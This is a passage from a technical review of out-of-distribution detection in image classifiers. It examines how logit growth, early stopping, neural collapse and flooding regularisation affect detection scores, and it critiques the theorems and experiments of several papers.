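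The theorem by Hein and colleagues depends on the network's architecture, so it applies equally to a network stopped at a training loss of 0.1 and one trained to 0.0001. Larger logits bring the region of high confidence closer, because doubling every logit roughly halves the factor by which an input must be scaled to reach a given confidence. But they also raise confidence on familiar images, and detection depends on how that compares with confidence on unfamiliar ones.

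### Why higher confidence need not harm detection

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant scales each input's maximum logit by that constant. This keeps the inputs in the same order, so the AUROC and FPR95 of the maximum-logit score do not change. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores also stay the same because they use only the features.

Scaling the logits can, by contrast, change how softmax confidence ranks inputs. In the earlier example, doubling the logits (2, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0, −10) reversed the order of the two inputs. The top class of the first input has a larger lead but two competitors, while that of the second has only one serious competitor. As the logits grow, the number of competitors matters less and the lead over the closest one matters more, so the order flips once $\alpha$ passes 1.39.

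If the first input is ID and the second is OOD, doubling the logits corrects their ranking. In the opposite case, it makes a correct ranking wrong. Logit growth can therefore raise or lower the AUROC of softmax confidence. With only two classes it has no effect, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits.

The ranking of inputs by energy score can also change when all logits grow by the same factor. Logits of (2, 2, 2) and (2.5, 0, 0) give energy scores of 3.10 and 2.65, but after tripling they give 7.10 and 7.50. However, the energy score always lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus $\log C$, so two inputs can swap places only if their maximum logits originally differ by less than $\log C$, which is 2.3 for ten classes. Zhu and colleagues used the energy score to measure the decline they reported, so uniform growth probably explains little of it.

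An engineer can also undo uniform growth in the logits by dividing them by a constant after training. The detector ODIN divides them by 10,000 and also alters each input slightly. On Zhu and colleagues' DenseNet-101 for CIFAR-10, ODIN had an average FPR95 of 42.3%, compared with 60.1% for ordinary softmax confidence. If large logits were the only problem, there would be little need to change the training.

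Rounding is an exception to this analysis. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, so very confident inputs can receive identical scores. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) looked for this problem in ResNet-18 networks and did not find it. In a set of pretrained networks, dividing the logits by ten to avoid it raised the average AUROC by only 0.3 points.

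### What has to change for detection to get worse

For detection to get worse, the scores of OOD inputs must rise relative to those of ID inputs. Hein and colleagues showed that the two can change separately. They added a term to the loss that lowers the network's confidence on noise images, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. For a CIFAR-10 network, average confidence barely changed on ordinary test images, from 0.949 to 0.948, but fell from 0.800 to 0.263 on images of house numbers. AUROC for house numbers rose from 85.0% to 98.1%. A network can therefore be highly confident on familiar images and still detect OOD images well, at least far-OOD ones. For the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100, confidence stayed at 0.764 and AUROC fell only slightly, from 85.6% to 85.2%.

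Pearce and colleagues asked why softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images as well as it does, given the result about inputs far from the data. Leaving out the constant term, the logit for class $c$ is

$$z_c = \lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert h(x) \rVert \cos\theta_c$$

where $w_c$ is the class's weight vector in the last layer and $\theta_c$ is the angle between that vector and the features. A network learns to respond to patterns that tell the training classes apart. Unfamiliar images tend to lack those patterns, or to have them in odd combinations, so their features are usually shorter and less well aligned with any class. Both effects lower confidence. Longer weight vectors multiply the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images alike, so they do not remove this difference.

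Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much of the detection error comes from the softmax layer. They trained ResNet-18 on each of five small image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. A score based on softmax probabilities averaged 88.4% AUROC, while a score that estimated how common an image's features were in the training data averaged 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point gap to the softmax layer, and the remaining 7.4 points below 100% to overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10 the figures were 3.6 and 10.7 points. The share attributed to overlap may be too high, since it includes any error in estimating how common the features are.

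If that division is roughly right, late training would do the most damage by making features overlap more. Pearce and colleagues did not compare checkpoints, so they did not test whether overlap increases. Late training could instead reduce the overlap, since it tends to pull the features of each class closer together, an effect known as neural collapse.

### The theorem of Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem adapted from *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022). POEM trains a classifier on real outliers as well as ID images. Before each epoch, it draws 400,000 outlier images and picks the 50,000 that seem closest to the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images.

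Both versions of the theorem use the same simplified model. The features of ID inputs form a round Gaussian cloud with centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions, and the outliers form an identical cloud centred at $-\mu$. The detector accepts an input as familiar if $\theta^\top x > 0$. To get $\theta$, it reverses the sign of the outliers' features and averages them with the ID features. For a random outlier, $\theta^\top x$ has mean $-\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$, so the share of outliers that the detector accepts is

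$$\text{FPR} = Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right), \qquad Q(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_s^\infty e^{-t^2/2}\,dt$$

$Q$ is the upper-tail probability of a standard Gaussian, and it falls as $s$ rises, from 15.9% at $s=1$ to 2.3% at $s=2$. Both papers call it "erf", which normally means a different function that rises with $s$. Ming and colleagues define it as the upper tail, and although Zhu and colleagues don't define it, their argument makes sense only with the same meaning.

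Zhu and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound on the quantity inside $Q$, and so an upper bound on the false positive rate:

$$\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 - \sigma^{1/2}\lVert\mu\rVert^{3/2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\left(|\alpha-\delta^*|+\epsilon\right)}{2\sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(d+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)+\lVert\mu\rVert^2}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\alpha$ is a constant unrelated to the scaling factor above. An ordinary classifier is not trained on outliers, so Zhu and colleagues suppose that it detects unfamiliar inputs as if it had been trained on "virtual" outliers from the second cloud. The term $|\alpha-\delta^*|$ represents the gap between these virtual outliers and real OOD data. A smaller gap lowers the limit on false positives, and they argue that returning the network to an earlier stage reduces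 the gap.

The theorem does not include training loss, training time or atypical examples. The key claim, that late training widens the gap, is an assumption. Zhu and colleagues justify it by noting that networks become more confident on OOD data as training goes on, but this is the observation the theorem is supposed to explain.

The assumptions also conflict with each other. One is that $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is much larger than $\sigma$, so the two clouds lie far apart. Another is that the virtual outliers are close to the boundary on average:

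$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i^\top\mu| \;\le\; |\alpha-\delta^*|+\epsilon$$

For ordinary draws from the outlier cloud, the left side is about $2\lVert\mu\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, which is 18 when $\lVert\mu\rVert = 3\sigma$. But the bound is above zero only if the right side is less than 7.6. Otherwise the theorem's upper limit on the false positive rate is 50% or more, which is useless. Ming and colleagues have a reason to expect outliers near the boundary, because their method selects them, but no step selects virtual outliers for being near it.

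Another problem with both versions is that a lower limit on the false positive rate is not evidence of better detection, even within the model, so Zhu and colleagues' case rests on their experiments. With $\sigma = 1$, $\lVert\mu\rVert = 3$, 1,000 dimensions, 1,000 ID examples and 1,000 ordinary outliers, the theorem limits the false positive rate to 79%, while the actual rate in this model is about 0.2%. If all the training outliers lie exactly on the boundary instead, the limit drops to 27%, but the actual rate on ordinary outliers rises to about 0.3%. The detector gets slightly worse because outliers on the boundary carry no information about the direction of $\mu$.

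### What early stopping provably improves

There is firmer theory about stopping early, but it concerns calibration. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied a linear two-class classifier trained by gradient descent. The inputs are Gaussian, and a true weight vector $w^*$ sets the probability of each label, so the labels are partly random. There are at least as many dimensions as training examples, which means that the classifier can fit every label, including those that are wrong by chance. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the predicted and the true probability:

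$$\mathcal{C}(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,p(w;x) - \Pr(y=1 \mid x)\,\big|^2$$

They prove that if training stops at the right time, this error goes to zero as the number of examples grows. The right time is when the training loss first falls to the level achieved by the true weights, or by a simplified version of them that keeps only the most important directions. This level is above zero because the labels are partly random, so even the true weights cannot predict them perfectly. If the true probability of the more likely label were always 90%, for example, the loss would be about 0.33, and pushing it lower would mean fitting the noise.

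If training instead continues to convergence, the weights grow without limit, so the predicted probabilities tend to 0 or 1 while the true probabilities lie in between. The calibration error then stays above a positive constant, and the expected loss on new data goes to infinity.

In a two-class linear model, the weight growth that ruins calibration has no effect on detection as measured by AUROC. Confidence depends only on the size of $w^\top x$, so scaling up $w$ leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.

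A change in the direction of the weights could affect detection, and Wu and colleagues show that direction matters for classification. For one class of problems, they prove that any classifier that fits all the noisy labels has an error above the best possible one by at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Halving this minimum gap would take an increase from a thousand examples to a trillion, far more than an early-stopped classifier needs.

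But a change in the direction of the weights could help or harm detection. Suppose ID inputs have two features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and a detector flags inputs with a low score $|w^\top x|$. Early in training the weights are (1, 0), and later they become (1, 5) because the classifier uses the second feature to fit noisy labels. Typical ID inputs score around 1 at both stages. An OOD input at (0, 1) scores 0 early and 5 late, so it becomes harder to detect. An OOD input at (2, −0.4) scores 2 early and 0 late, so it becomes easier to detect. Wu and colleagues define calibration only for inputs from the training distribution, and their theorems do not establish which case is more common.

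It is also unclear how much of this applies to image classifiers, because the benefit depends on noisy labels and most CIFAR-10 images clearly belong to one class. In the experiment by Soudry and colleagues, validation error on CIFAR-10 was still falling slightly after training error had reached zero. The stopping time also depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for linear models like theirs, early stopping produces weights within 45 degrees of those from a matching amount of weight decay, and of broadly similar length. If early stopping helps detection mainly by regularising the network in this way, stronger weight decay should help too, which gives an indirect test. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, stronger weight decay improved detection with WRN-40-4 but worsened it with DenseNet-101.

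## Neural collapse: why training past zero error may help detection

Late in training, the model's features change as its confidence grows, and the change in features is the best argument against stopping early. After training error reaches zero, further training pulls the features of each class towards a single point and moves the points for different classes apart. Familiar inputs then occupy a small, regular part of the feature space, and unfamiliar inputs may fall outside it.

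### What collapses

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this process neural collapse. They trained three types of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets and kept going long after training error had vanished, for 350 epochs in the case of CIFAR-10. They call the period after zero error the terminal phase, and in practice date it from the epoch when training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet. Four things happen as training proceeds:

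1. The features of each class gather at the class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the average of all features, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. The final layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's average.
4. The network's decisions come to match a simple rule, which picks the class with the nearest average.

The usual measure of the first change compares the scatter within classes to the spread between them:

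$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

$\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their own class averages, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. The pseudoinverse $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ inverts $\Sigma_B$ in the directions where class averages differ and is zero in all other directions. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. A value of zero means complete collapse.

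Suppose a network has three features and three classes, with class averages at (1, 0, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87, 0) for dogs and (−0.5, −0.87, 0) for trucks. These points form an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. If the features scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, NC1 is 0.33. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, NC1 falls to 0.013. Scatter in the third direction, perpendicular to the triangle, has no effect on NC1. With ten classes, the averages span nine of the 512 feature directions in ResNet-18.

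When features and final-layer weights are limited in size, cross-entropy reaches its lowest possible value only if the features have fully collapsed. *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023) uses this result to explain why ordinary training discards differences between images of the same class.

Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy rose between zero error and the last epoch for 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points over all 21. The comparison slightly favours the last epoch, because they chose each learning rate by its last-epoch test error. They did not measure OOD detection.

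They also computed NC1 on training images, whereas a detector must handle new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that ResNet-18's features collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training images but not on the test images. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training data was associated with worse performance on test data or on new tasks.

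### Why collapse could help or hurt

In the three-class example, an OOD image with features (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) lies mostly outside the plane of the class averages, so it is easy to tell apart from a collapsed class. An image at (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) is harder to detect because it is only 0.17 from the cat average. With a standard deviation of 0.5, cats typically lie about 0.87 from that average, so the OOD image is closer to it than most cats are. With a standard deviation of 0.05, cats typically lie about 0.09 away, so the OOD image stands out.

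This works only if the OOD image stays where it is. The training that pulls cats towards their average may also pull in other images that share some of their features. If it pulls them in just as quickly, collapse doesn't help detection, and if they end up at the cat average, no score based on these features can detect them.

Collapse also lines up the final layer's weights with the class averages, so the logits depend only on the part of a feature vector that lies in the plane. Images with feature vectors (0.9, 0, 0) and (0.9, 0, 3) get the same logits, although the second is far from every class. A score computed from the features can separate them.

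*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), a theoretical paper about training on one task after another, proves that a fully collapsed network is maximally uncertain, on average, about inputs outside the space spanned by the class averages. This offers limited reassurance about detection, because the proof defines OOD data as data outside this space and the result concerns only the average output. A three-class network that confidently labelled a third of the unfamiliar images "cat", a third "dog" and a third "truck" would also have a uniform average output.

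### Detectors that rely on collapse

In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) tested whether OOD inputs miss the class directions. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches, for 6,000 steps. At regular intervals, they measured the angle between the average feature vector of an OOD dataset and each class average. The angles approached 90 degrees as training went on, both when the OOD dataset was CIFAR-100 and when it was images of house numbers.

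Their score, NECO, is the share of a feature vector's length that lies in the main directions of the training data:

$$S_{\text{NECO}}(x) = \frac{\lVert P\,h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

$P$ projects the features onto the $d$ directions in which the training features vary most. In the three-class example, with $d = 2$, a typical cat image scores close to 1 and the OOD image at (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) scores 0.16. For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues also multiply the score by the maximum logit.

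A perpendicular average does not guarantee that NECO can detect individual OOD images. Suppose three OOD images lie very close to the three class averages, each with a third coordinate of 0.1. Their average is (0, 0, 0.1), which is perpendicular to every class average, yet each image has a NECO score of 0.995. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the average OOD vector. They also plot individual OOD images, which mostly fall near the origin and away from the class clusters.

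The table shows their AUROC results for ResNet-18.

| Training data | OOD images | Softmax confidence | Energy score | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.1% | 85.5% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 92.1% | 94.0% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 77.3% | 76.4% | 88.6% |

NECO did best on house numbers, which are far-OOD, but did worse than softmax confidence at detecting CIFAR-10 images with networks trained on CIFAR-100. This fits the worry that inputs resembling the training classes end up near the class averages.

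It is also unclear how much NECO's performance depends on neural collapse. Ben Ammar and colleagues chose $d$ separately for each OOD dataset, taking the value with the lowest FPR95, which inflates the results. For the CIFAR-10 network, the best values were 130 and 250, far more than the nine directions that would remain after full collapse. They also measured detection only after training had finished, so their main results compare detectors and don't show that longer training improves detection.

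*MahaVar* (2026) also uses this geometry, but scores an input by how much its Mahalanobis distances to the classes vary. After collapse, a cat image is very close to one class average and equally far from the others, while an input outside the plane is at a similar distance from all of them. *BootOOD* (2025) warns that many collapse-based methods assume a large angle between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

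*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) goes further and argues that collapse causes detectors to miss simple geometric OOD inputs. According to the paper, collapse concentrates the variation in the features into a few directions useful for classification, which leaves the network insensitive to other structure.

### Direction and length

In an earlier paper, *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Haas, Yolland and Rabus studied collapse and detection together. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 classifiers with fifteen random seeds, adding a step that rescales every feature vector to length one. The normalised networks collapsed earlier and, after a small fraction of the training time, detected OOD inputs at least as well as the benchmark's networks. The worst results across seeds also improved substantially.

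Haas and colleagues link collapse to better detection but do not present it as the full explanation. Normalisation changes more than the timing of collapse, so collapse and better detection could occur together without one causing the other.

The 2023 paper argues that one part of collapse is harmful. Under cross-entropy, all feature vectors tend towards the same length, so length is a poor indicator of how familiar an image is. Normalising the vectors during training prevents this. The loss then depends only on a vector's direction, so each gradient is perpendicular to the vector, and a perpendicular step always makes it longer. For example, a vector of length 10 that moves one unit sideways grows to about 10.05. The next forward pass rescales the vector to compute the loss, but the vector before rescaling keeps its extra length.

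Haas and colleagues switched off the normalisation after training and used the length of the feature vector as the detection score. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for only 60 epochs, this score detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 97.4% and CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 88.7%. Feature length was not a competitive score when the network was trained without normalisation.

Later papers disagree about what Haas and colleagues' work shows. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapse helps detection, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as evidence that collapse harms detection. Both readings make sense if collapse in direction helps and collapse in length hurts, since normalisation encourages the first and prevents the second. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the two separately.

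### Making features collapse more or less

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) changed the strength of collapse by changing the network. They added two layers, called a projector, before the final layer, and trained classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes for 100 epochs. They fixed the projector's weights in a symmetrical pattern like the one that collapse produces, and rescaled its output to length one. They used the energy score to detect OOD inputs and averaged the results over eight OOD datasets.

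The following results are for VGG17, a 17-layer network. A lower NC1 means stronger collapse.

| Projector | NC1 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Trainable weights | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| No rescaling to length one | 0.579 | 68.9% |
| One layer instead of two | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Wider layers | 0.320 | 69.7% |

Harun and colleagues conclude that stronger collapse improves detection. The second and third rows support this, because collapse weakened and detection got worse, but the last two rows do not, because both networks had a lower NC1 than the full method and still detected worse. Their class averages were less evenly arranged, so NC1 may measure the wrong part of collapse. With a small vision transformer, the full method improved FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2% even though NC1 rose from 2.47 to 2.75.

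The baselines were also very weak. Without the projector and the other changes, FPR95 was 94.9% for VGG17 and 97.4% for ResNet-18, while random guessing would give 95%. The method clearly improved detection in these networks, but this is little evidence about whether more collapse would help a network that already detects well.

Harun and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.77 between collapse and detection across different layers of VGG17. Deeper layers differ from earlier ones in many ways besides collapse, so the fixed-weight experiment is better evidence than this correlation.

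Their training recipe shows that strong collapse does not require a training loss near zero. They used label smoothing partly because it strengthens collapse. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class below 1. In their setup the target is about 0.90, and a model that matches it has an ordinary cross-entropy of about 0.10. So even if collapse helps detection, it doesn't follow that an engineer should drive the loss to zero.

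Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, got the opposite result from Harun and colleagues. Ray trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, an added penalty that makes each class's features more compact. CenterLoss improved classification but lowered the average AUROC across house numbers, 50 CIFAR-100 classes and random noise from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray's explanation is that very tight clusters reduce the gaps between classes and distort the covariance matrix used to compute Mahalanobis distance.

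A gap of 1.1 or 1.2 points could easily be chance, because detection varies so much between training runs. The detector also combined Mahalanobis distance with two other scores, using a small network whose training included 5,000 of the house-number images. The result therefore does not isolate the effect on the features, but it does show that a change that tightens the classes and improves accuracy need not improve detection.

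### Collapse and the choice of detector

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, asked instead whether collapse predicts which detectors will work best. They trained VGG-13 networks from scratch and fine-tuned vision transformers on four image datasets, then compared 22 detection scores. They varied the architecture, dataset and training method, but not the length of training or the strength of collapse by itself.

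Detectors tended to rank similarly on networks with similar collapse measures, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. After the researchers controlled for performance on ID data, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.59. Scores based on class averages or the boundaries between classes did better in more collapsed networks, while scores based on gradients, or on how well a few directions could reconstruct the features, did better in less collapsed ones.

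They then used eight collapse measures to predict a shortlist of good detectors for ResNet-18 networks left out of the predictor's training data. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the best detector on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best of all 22. But each shortlist had about eight detectors, and the best of several has an advantage over any single choice. Random shortlists of the same size achieved more than half of the gain. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones.

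This can help someone choose a detector, but it does not show whether collapse makes detection better or worse overall. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe their results as correlational. They leave it to future work to test causation by training networks with controlled degrees of collapse.

### Features, logits and timing

Zhu and colleagues measured their late decline with a score computed from logits. Perhaps late training damages the logits while improving the features. The results do not divide that neatly:

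| Study | What varied | Score computed from | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Training length | Logits | Worse late in training |
| Colombo and colleagues | Training length | Logits and features | Usually worse with longer training |
| Haas and colleagues (2022) | Feature normalisation, which brought earlier collapse | Features | As good or better with normalisation |
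| Harun and colleagues | Strength of collapse | Logits | Usually better with collapse |
| Ray | Strength of collapse | Mainly features | Slightly worse with collapse |

The type of score doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because Harun and colleagues found an improvement with logits and Colombo and colleagues found a decline with features. It may still matter in particular networks, since logits are unaffected by anything outside the plane of the class averages. Settling this would require measuring both kinds of score on the same checkpoints.

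Timing may explain part of the disagreement. At epoch 60, Zhu and colleagues' DenseNet-101 still misclassified at least 193 of its 50,000 training images, the ones in their atypical set. Its training accuracy was therefore no higher than 99.6%, below the 99.9% that Papyan and colleagues use to mark the start of the terminal phase. The decline in detection began before that phase, and the run ended at epoch 100, whereas Papyan and colleagues trained for 350 epochs. Detection could in principle get worse as the network learns its last few images, then recover as the features collapse.

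The decline that Cheng and colleagues found occurred when training error was already close to zero, which is evidence against a full recovery. Early stopping may also keep some of the benefits of collapse, since *MahaVar* notes that the characteristic geometry starts to appear well before collapse is complete.

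## Flooding: how it holds the loss up and what it was shown to do

Flooding holds the training loss near a chosen flood level $b$, whereas early stopping sets when training ends. Ishida and colleagues designed flooding for networks that can classify their whole training set correctly. Training continues as usual, but whenever the loss drops below $b$, the next update pushes it back up.

### The objective and the one line of code

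Let $J(w)$ be the training loss of a network with weights $w$. Flooding replaces it with

$$\tilde J(w) = |J(w) - b| + b$$

Above the flood level, $\tilde J$ equals $J$ and training is ordinary gradient descent. Below it, $\tilde J = 2b - J$, so lowering $\tilde J$ means raising $J$. The gradient keeps its size and changes sign:

$$\nabla \tilde J(w) = \begin{cases} \nabla J(w) & \text{if } J(w) > b \\ -\nabla J(w) & \text{if } J(w) < b \end{cases}$$

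With $b = 0.05$, a loss of 0.20 gives an objective of 0.20, and the next step is gradient descent on the loss. A loss of 0.03 gives an objective of 0.07, and the next step is gradient ascent on the loss. The final $+\,b$ doesn't affect the gradient and only makes the objective equal to the ordinary loss above the flood level.

In PyTorch, a common library for training networks, the method takes one extra line after the program has computed the loss:

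```
flood = (loss - b).abs() + b
```

The program then computes gradients from `flood` instead of `loss`. The optimiser, weight decay and data augmentation can stay the same. Ishida and colleagues note a precursor in weakly supervised learning, where the estimated training loss can drop below zero and gradient ascent brings it back up.

Weight decay, dropout and label smoothing also make a very low loss harder to reach. But it's hard to predict what training loss a given amount of weight decay will produce, and a large network may get close to zero anyway. With flooding, the engineer sets the training loss directly, because the flood level is itself a training loss.

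A model can classify every training example correctly and still have a positive training loss, because its probability for the correct class is below 1. If it misclassifies an example, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss on that example is at least 0.69. An average training loss of 0.05 is therefore compatible with an error rate anywhere from zero to about 7%. Flooding controls only this average, not how much each example contributes to it.

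### What changes with mini-batches

Networks usually train on mini-batches, small groups of examples, and the program applies the line above to each batch separately. This changes the objective. Suppose $b = 0.1$ and the training data consists of two batches with losses of 0.05 and 0.15. The average loss is 0.10, so the full-batch objective is

$$|0.10 - 0.1| + 0.1 = 0.10$$

which is its lowest possible value. Batch by batch, the objective is

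$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.05 - 0.1| + 0.1\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.15 - 0.1| + 0.1\big) = 0.15$$

Full-batch training would already have reached its minimum here. Mini-batch training still raises the loss on the first batch and lowers it on the second. It can reach its minimum only if every batch has a loss of exactly $b$.

Because the absolute value is convex, the average over batches can never be lower than the full-batch objective. Mini-batch flooding therefore minimises an upper bound on that objective, as Ishida and colleagues note. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) add in *iFlood* that the gap widens as batches get smaller, since the average loss of a smaller batch varies more. Whether an example's loss goes up or down then depends partly on which other examples share its batch.

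### Why alternating steps reduce the gradient

Once the loss is near the flood level, training alternates between descent and ascent. Ishida and colleagues expected the network to wander at random around the flood level and drift into a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, showed that the alternating steps do not cancel out but move the network in a particular direction.

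Take one descent step with learning rate $\eta$, then one ascent step:

$$w' = w - \eta \nabla J(w), \qquad w'' = w' + \eta \nabla J(w')$$

The second step uses the gradient at $w'$, which differs slightly from the gradient at $w$. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $w$, then for a small learning rate

$$\nabla J(w') \approx \nabla J(w) - \eta H \nabla J(w)$$

Substituting this into the second step cancels the terms in $\eta$ and leaves a term in $\eta^2$:

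$$w'' \approx w - \eta^2 H \nabla J(w) = w - \frac{\eta^2}{2} \nabla \lVert \nabla J(w) \rVert^2$$

The last equality holds because the gradient of $\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$ is $2H\nabla J$. Together, the two steps approximate one small step of gradient descent on the squared length of the gradient. Ascent followed by descent gives the same approximate result.

A loss with two weights shows the effect. Let $J = \frac{1}{2}(4u^2 + v^2)$, which is four times as curved along $u$ as along $v$, and let $\eta = 0.1$. A descent step multiplies $u$ by 0.6 and $v$ by 0.9, and an ascent step multiplies them by 1.4 and 1.1. After one of each, $u$ has shrunk by 16% and $v$ by only 1%. Flooding therefore needs an occasional extra ascent step to keep the loss at $b$, but $u$ still shrinks towards zero, and almost all the loss eventually comes from $v$. The squared gradient length is $8b$ when all the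 loss comes from $u$ and $2b$ when it all comes from $v$, so the slope becomes gentler while the loss stays the same.

Karakida and colleagues tested the prediction by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a flood level of 0.05. The loss approached that level around the tenth epoch, and the gradient then began to shrink. Higher initial learning rates led to smaller gradients at the end of training, which matches the theory that the effect grows with the learning rate $\eta$. Networks trained without flooding ended with gradients close to zero at every learning rate, because their loss was close to zero. Flooding therefore leaves larger gradients than ordinary training, but it reduces the gradient among networks with about the same positive loss.

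The derivation assumes that the descent and ascent steps both use the full training data. With mini-batches, they use different examples, so their gradients do not cancel, and the difference between the gradients can be much larger than the $\eta^2$ term. The experiment suggests that the effect still occurs with mini-batches, at least for ResNet-18.

Ishida and colleagues found that the test loss became flatter as flooding went on, but this does not establish that flooding helps detection. Cheng and colleagues found that small random changes to a trained network's weights could change its AUROC sharply even where classification was stable, so a detection score may still change sharply in a region where the loss is flat.

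### The original experiments

Ishida and colleagues first tested flooding on synthetic data with two classes and 100 training points. The classes formed two overlapping Gaussian clouds, two interleaved spirals, or two areas separated by a wavy line. They flipped 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels and trained a network with five hidden layers for 500 epochs. They tried flood levels from 0 to 0.50 and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. For early stopping, they kept the epoch with the best validation accuracy. The table shows average test accuracy over ten trials with 10% of labels flipped.

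| Data | Ordinary training | Early stopping | Flooding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 78.44% | 81.09% | 83.59% | 83.87% |
| Spiral | 82.38% | 84.48% | 87.64% | 88.01% |
| Sinusoid | 78.47% | 83.88% | 85.78% | 85.10% |

Flooding did better than early stopping on all three datasets, and adding early stopping to it made little difference. The benefit depended on the label noise. With 1% of labels flipped, flooding raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the two Gaussians and by 0.04 points on the sinusoid data.

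Noisier labels also needed higher flood levels. For the two Gaussians, the average chosen level rose from 0.17 to 0.22 to 0.32 as the noise increased. This fits Wu and colleagues' theory of early stopping, in which noisier labels require a higher training loss.

The second set of experiments used standard image datasets with their original labels, and flood levels from 0 to 0.10. These are the results for ResNet-44 without early stopping:

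| Training data | Set-up | Ordinary training | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 75.38% | 75.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmentation and learning-rate decay | 88.05% | 89.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 46.00% | 45.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Augmentation and learning-rate decay | 63.38% | 63.70% |

The gain of 1.56 points on CIFAR-10 with augmentation is the only large one here. Early stopping gave 88.06% in that set-up, almost exactly the same as ordinary training. For house numbers with weight decay and no early stopping, the flood level that did best on the validation data was zero, which means no flooding. The best combination of methods on each dataset always included flooding, as Ishida and colleagues emphasise, but several of the margins are small. When Xie and colleagues later trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 repeatedly with flooding, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.29 points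 across runs.

Later comparisons were less favourable. Xie and colleagues measured accuracy of 94.59% without flooding and 94.58% with it on CIFAR-10, and 77.24% without and 77.25% with it on ImageNet. They found a gain of 0.39 points on CIFAR-100, but Bae, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *AdaFlood*, found a drop of 0.53 to 0.71 points on the same dataset. Flooding seems to have little reliable effect on accuracy on correctly labelled images, but the case for it is stronger when labels are wrong.

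Flooding improved the test loss more clearly than the accuracy. Without flooding, the test loss tended to rise late in training, as it did in the network that Soudry and colleagues trained for 4,000 epochs. With flooding, it usually fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Flooding probably improves the test loss partly because holding the training loss above zero limits the growth of the logits.

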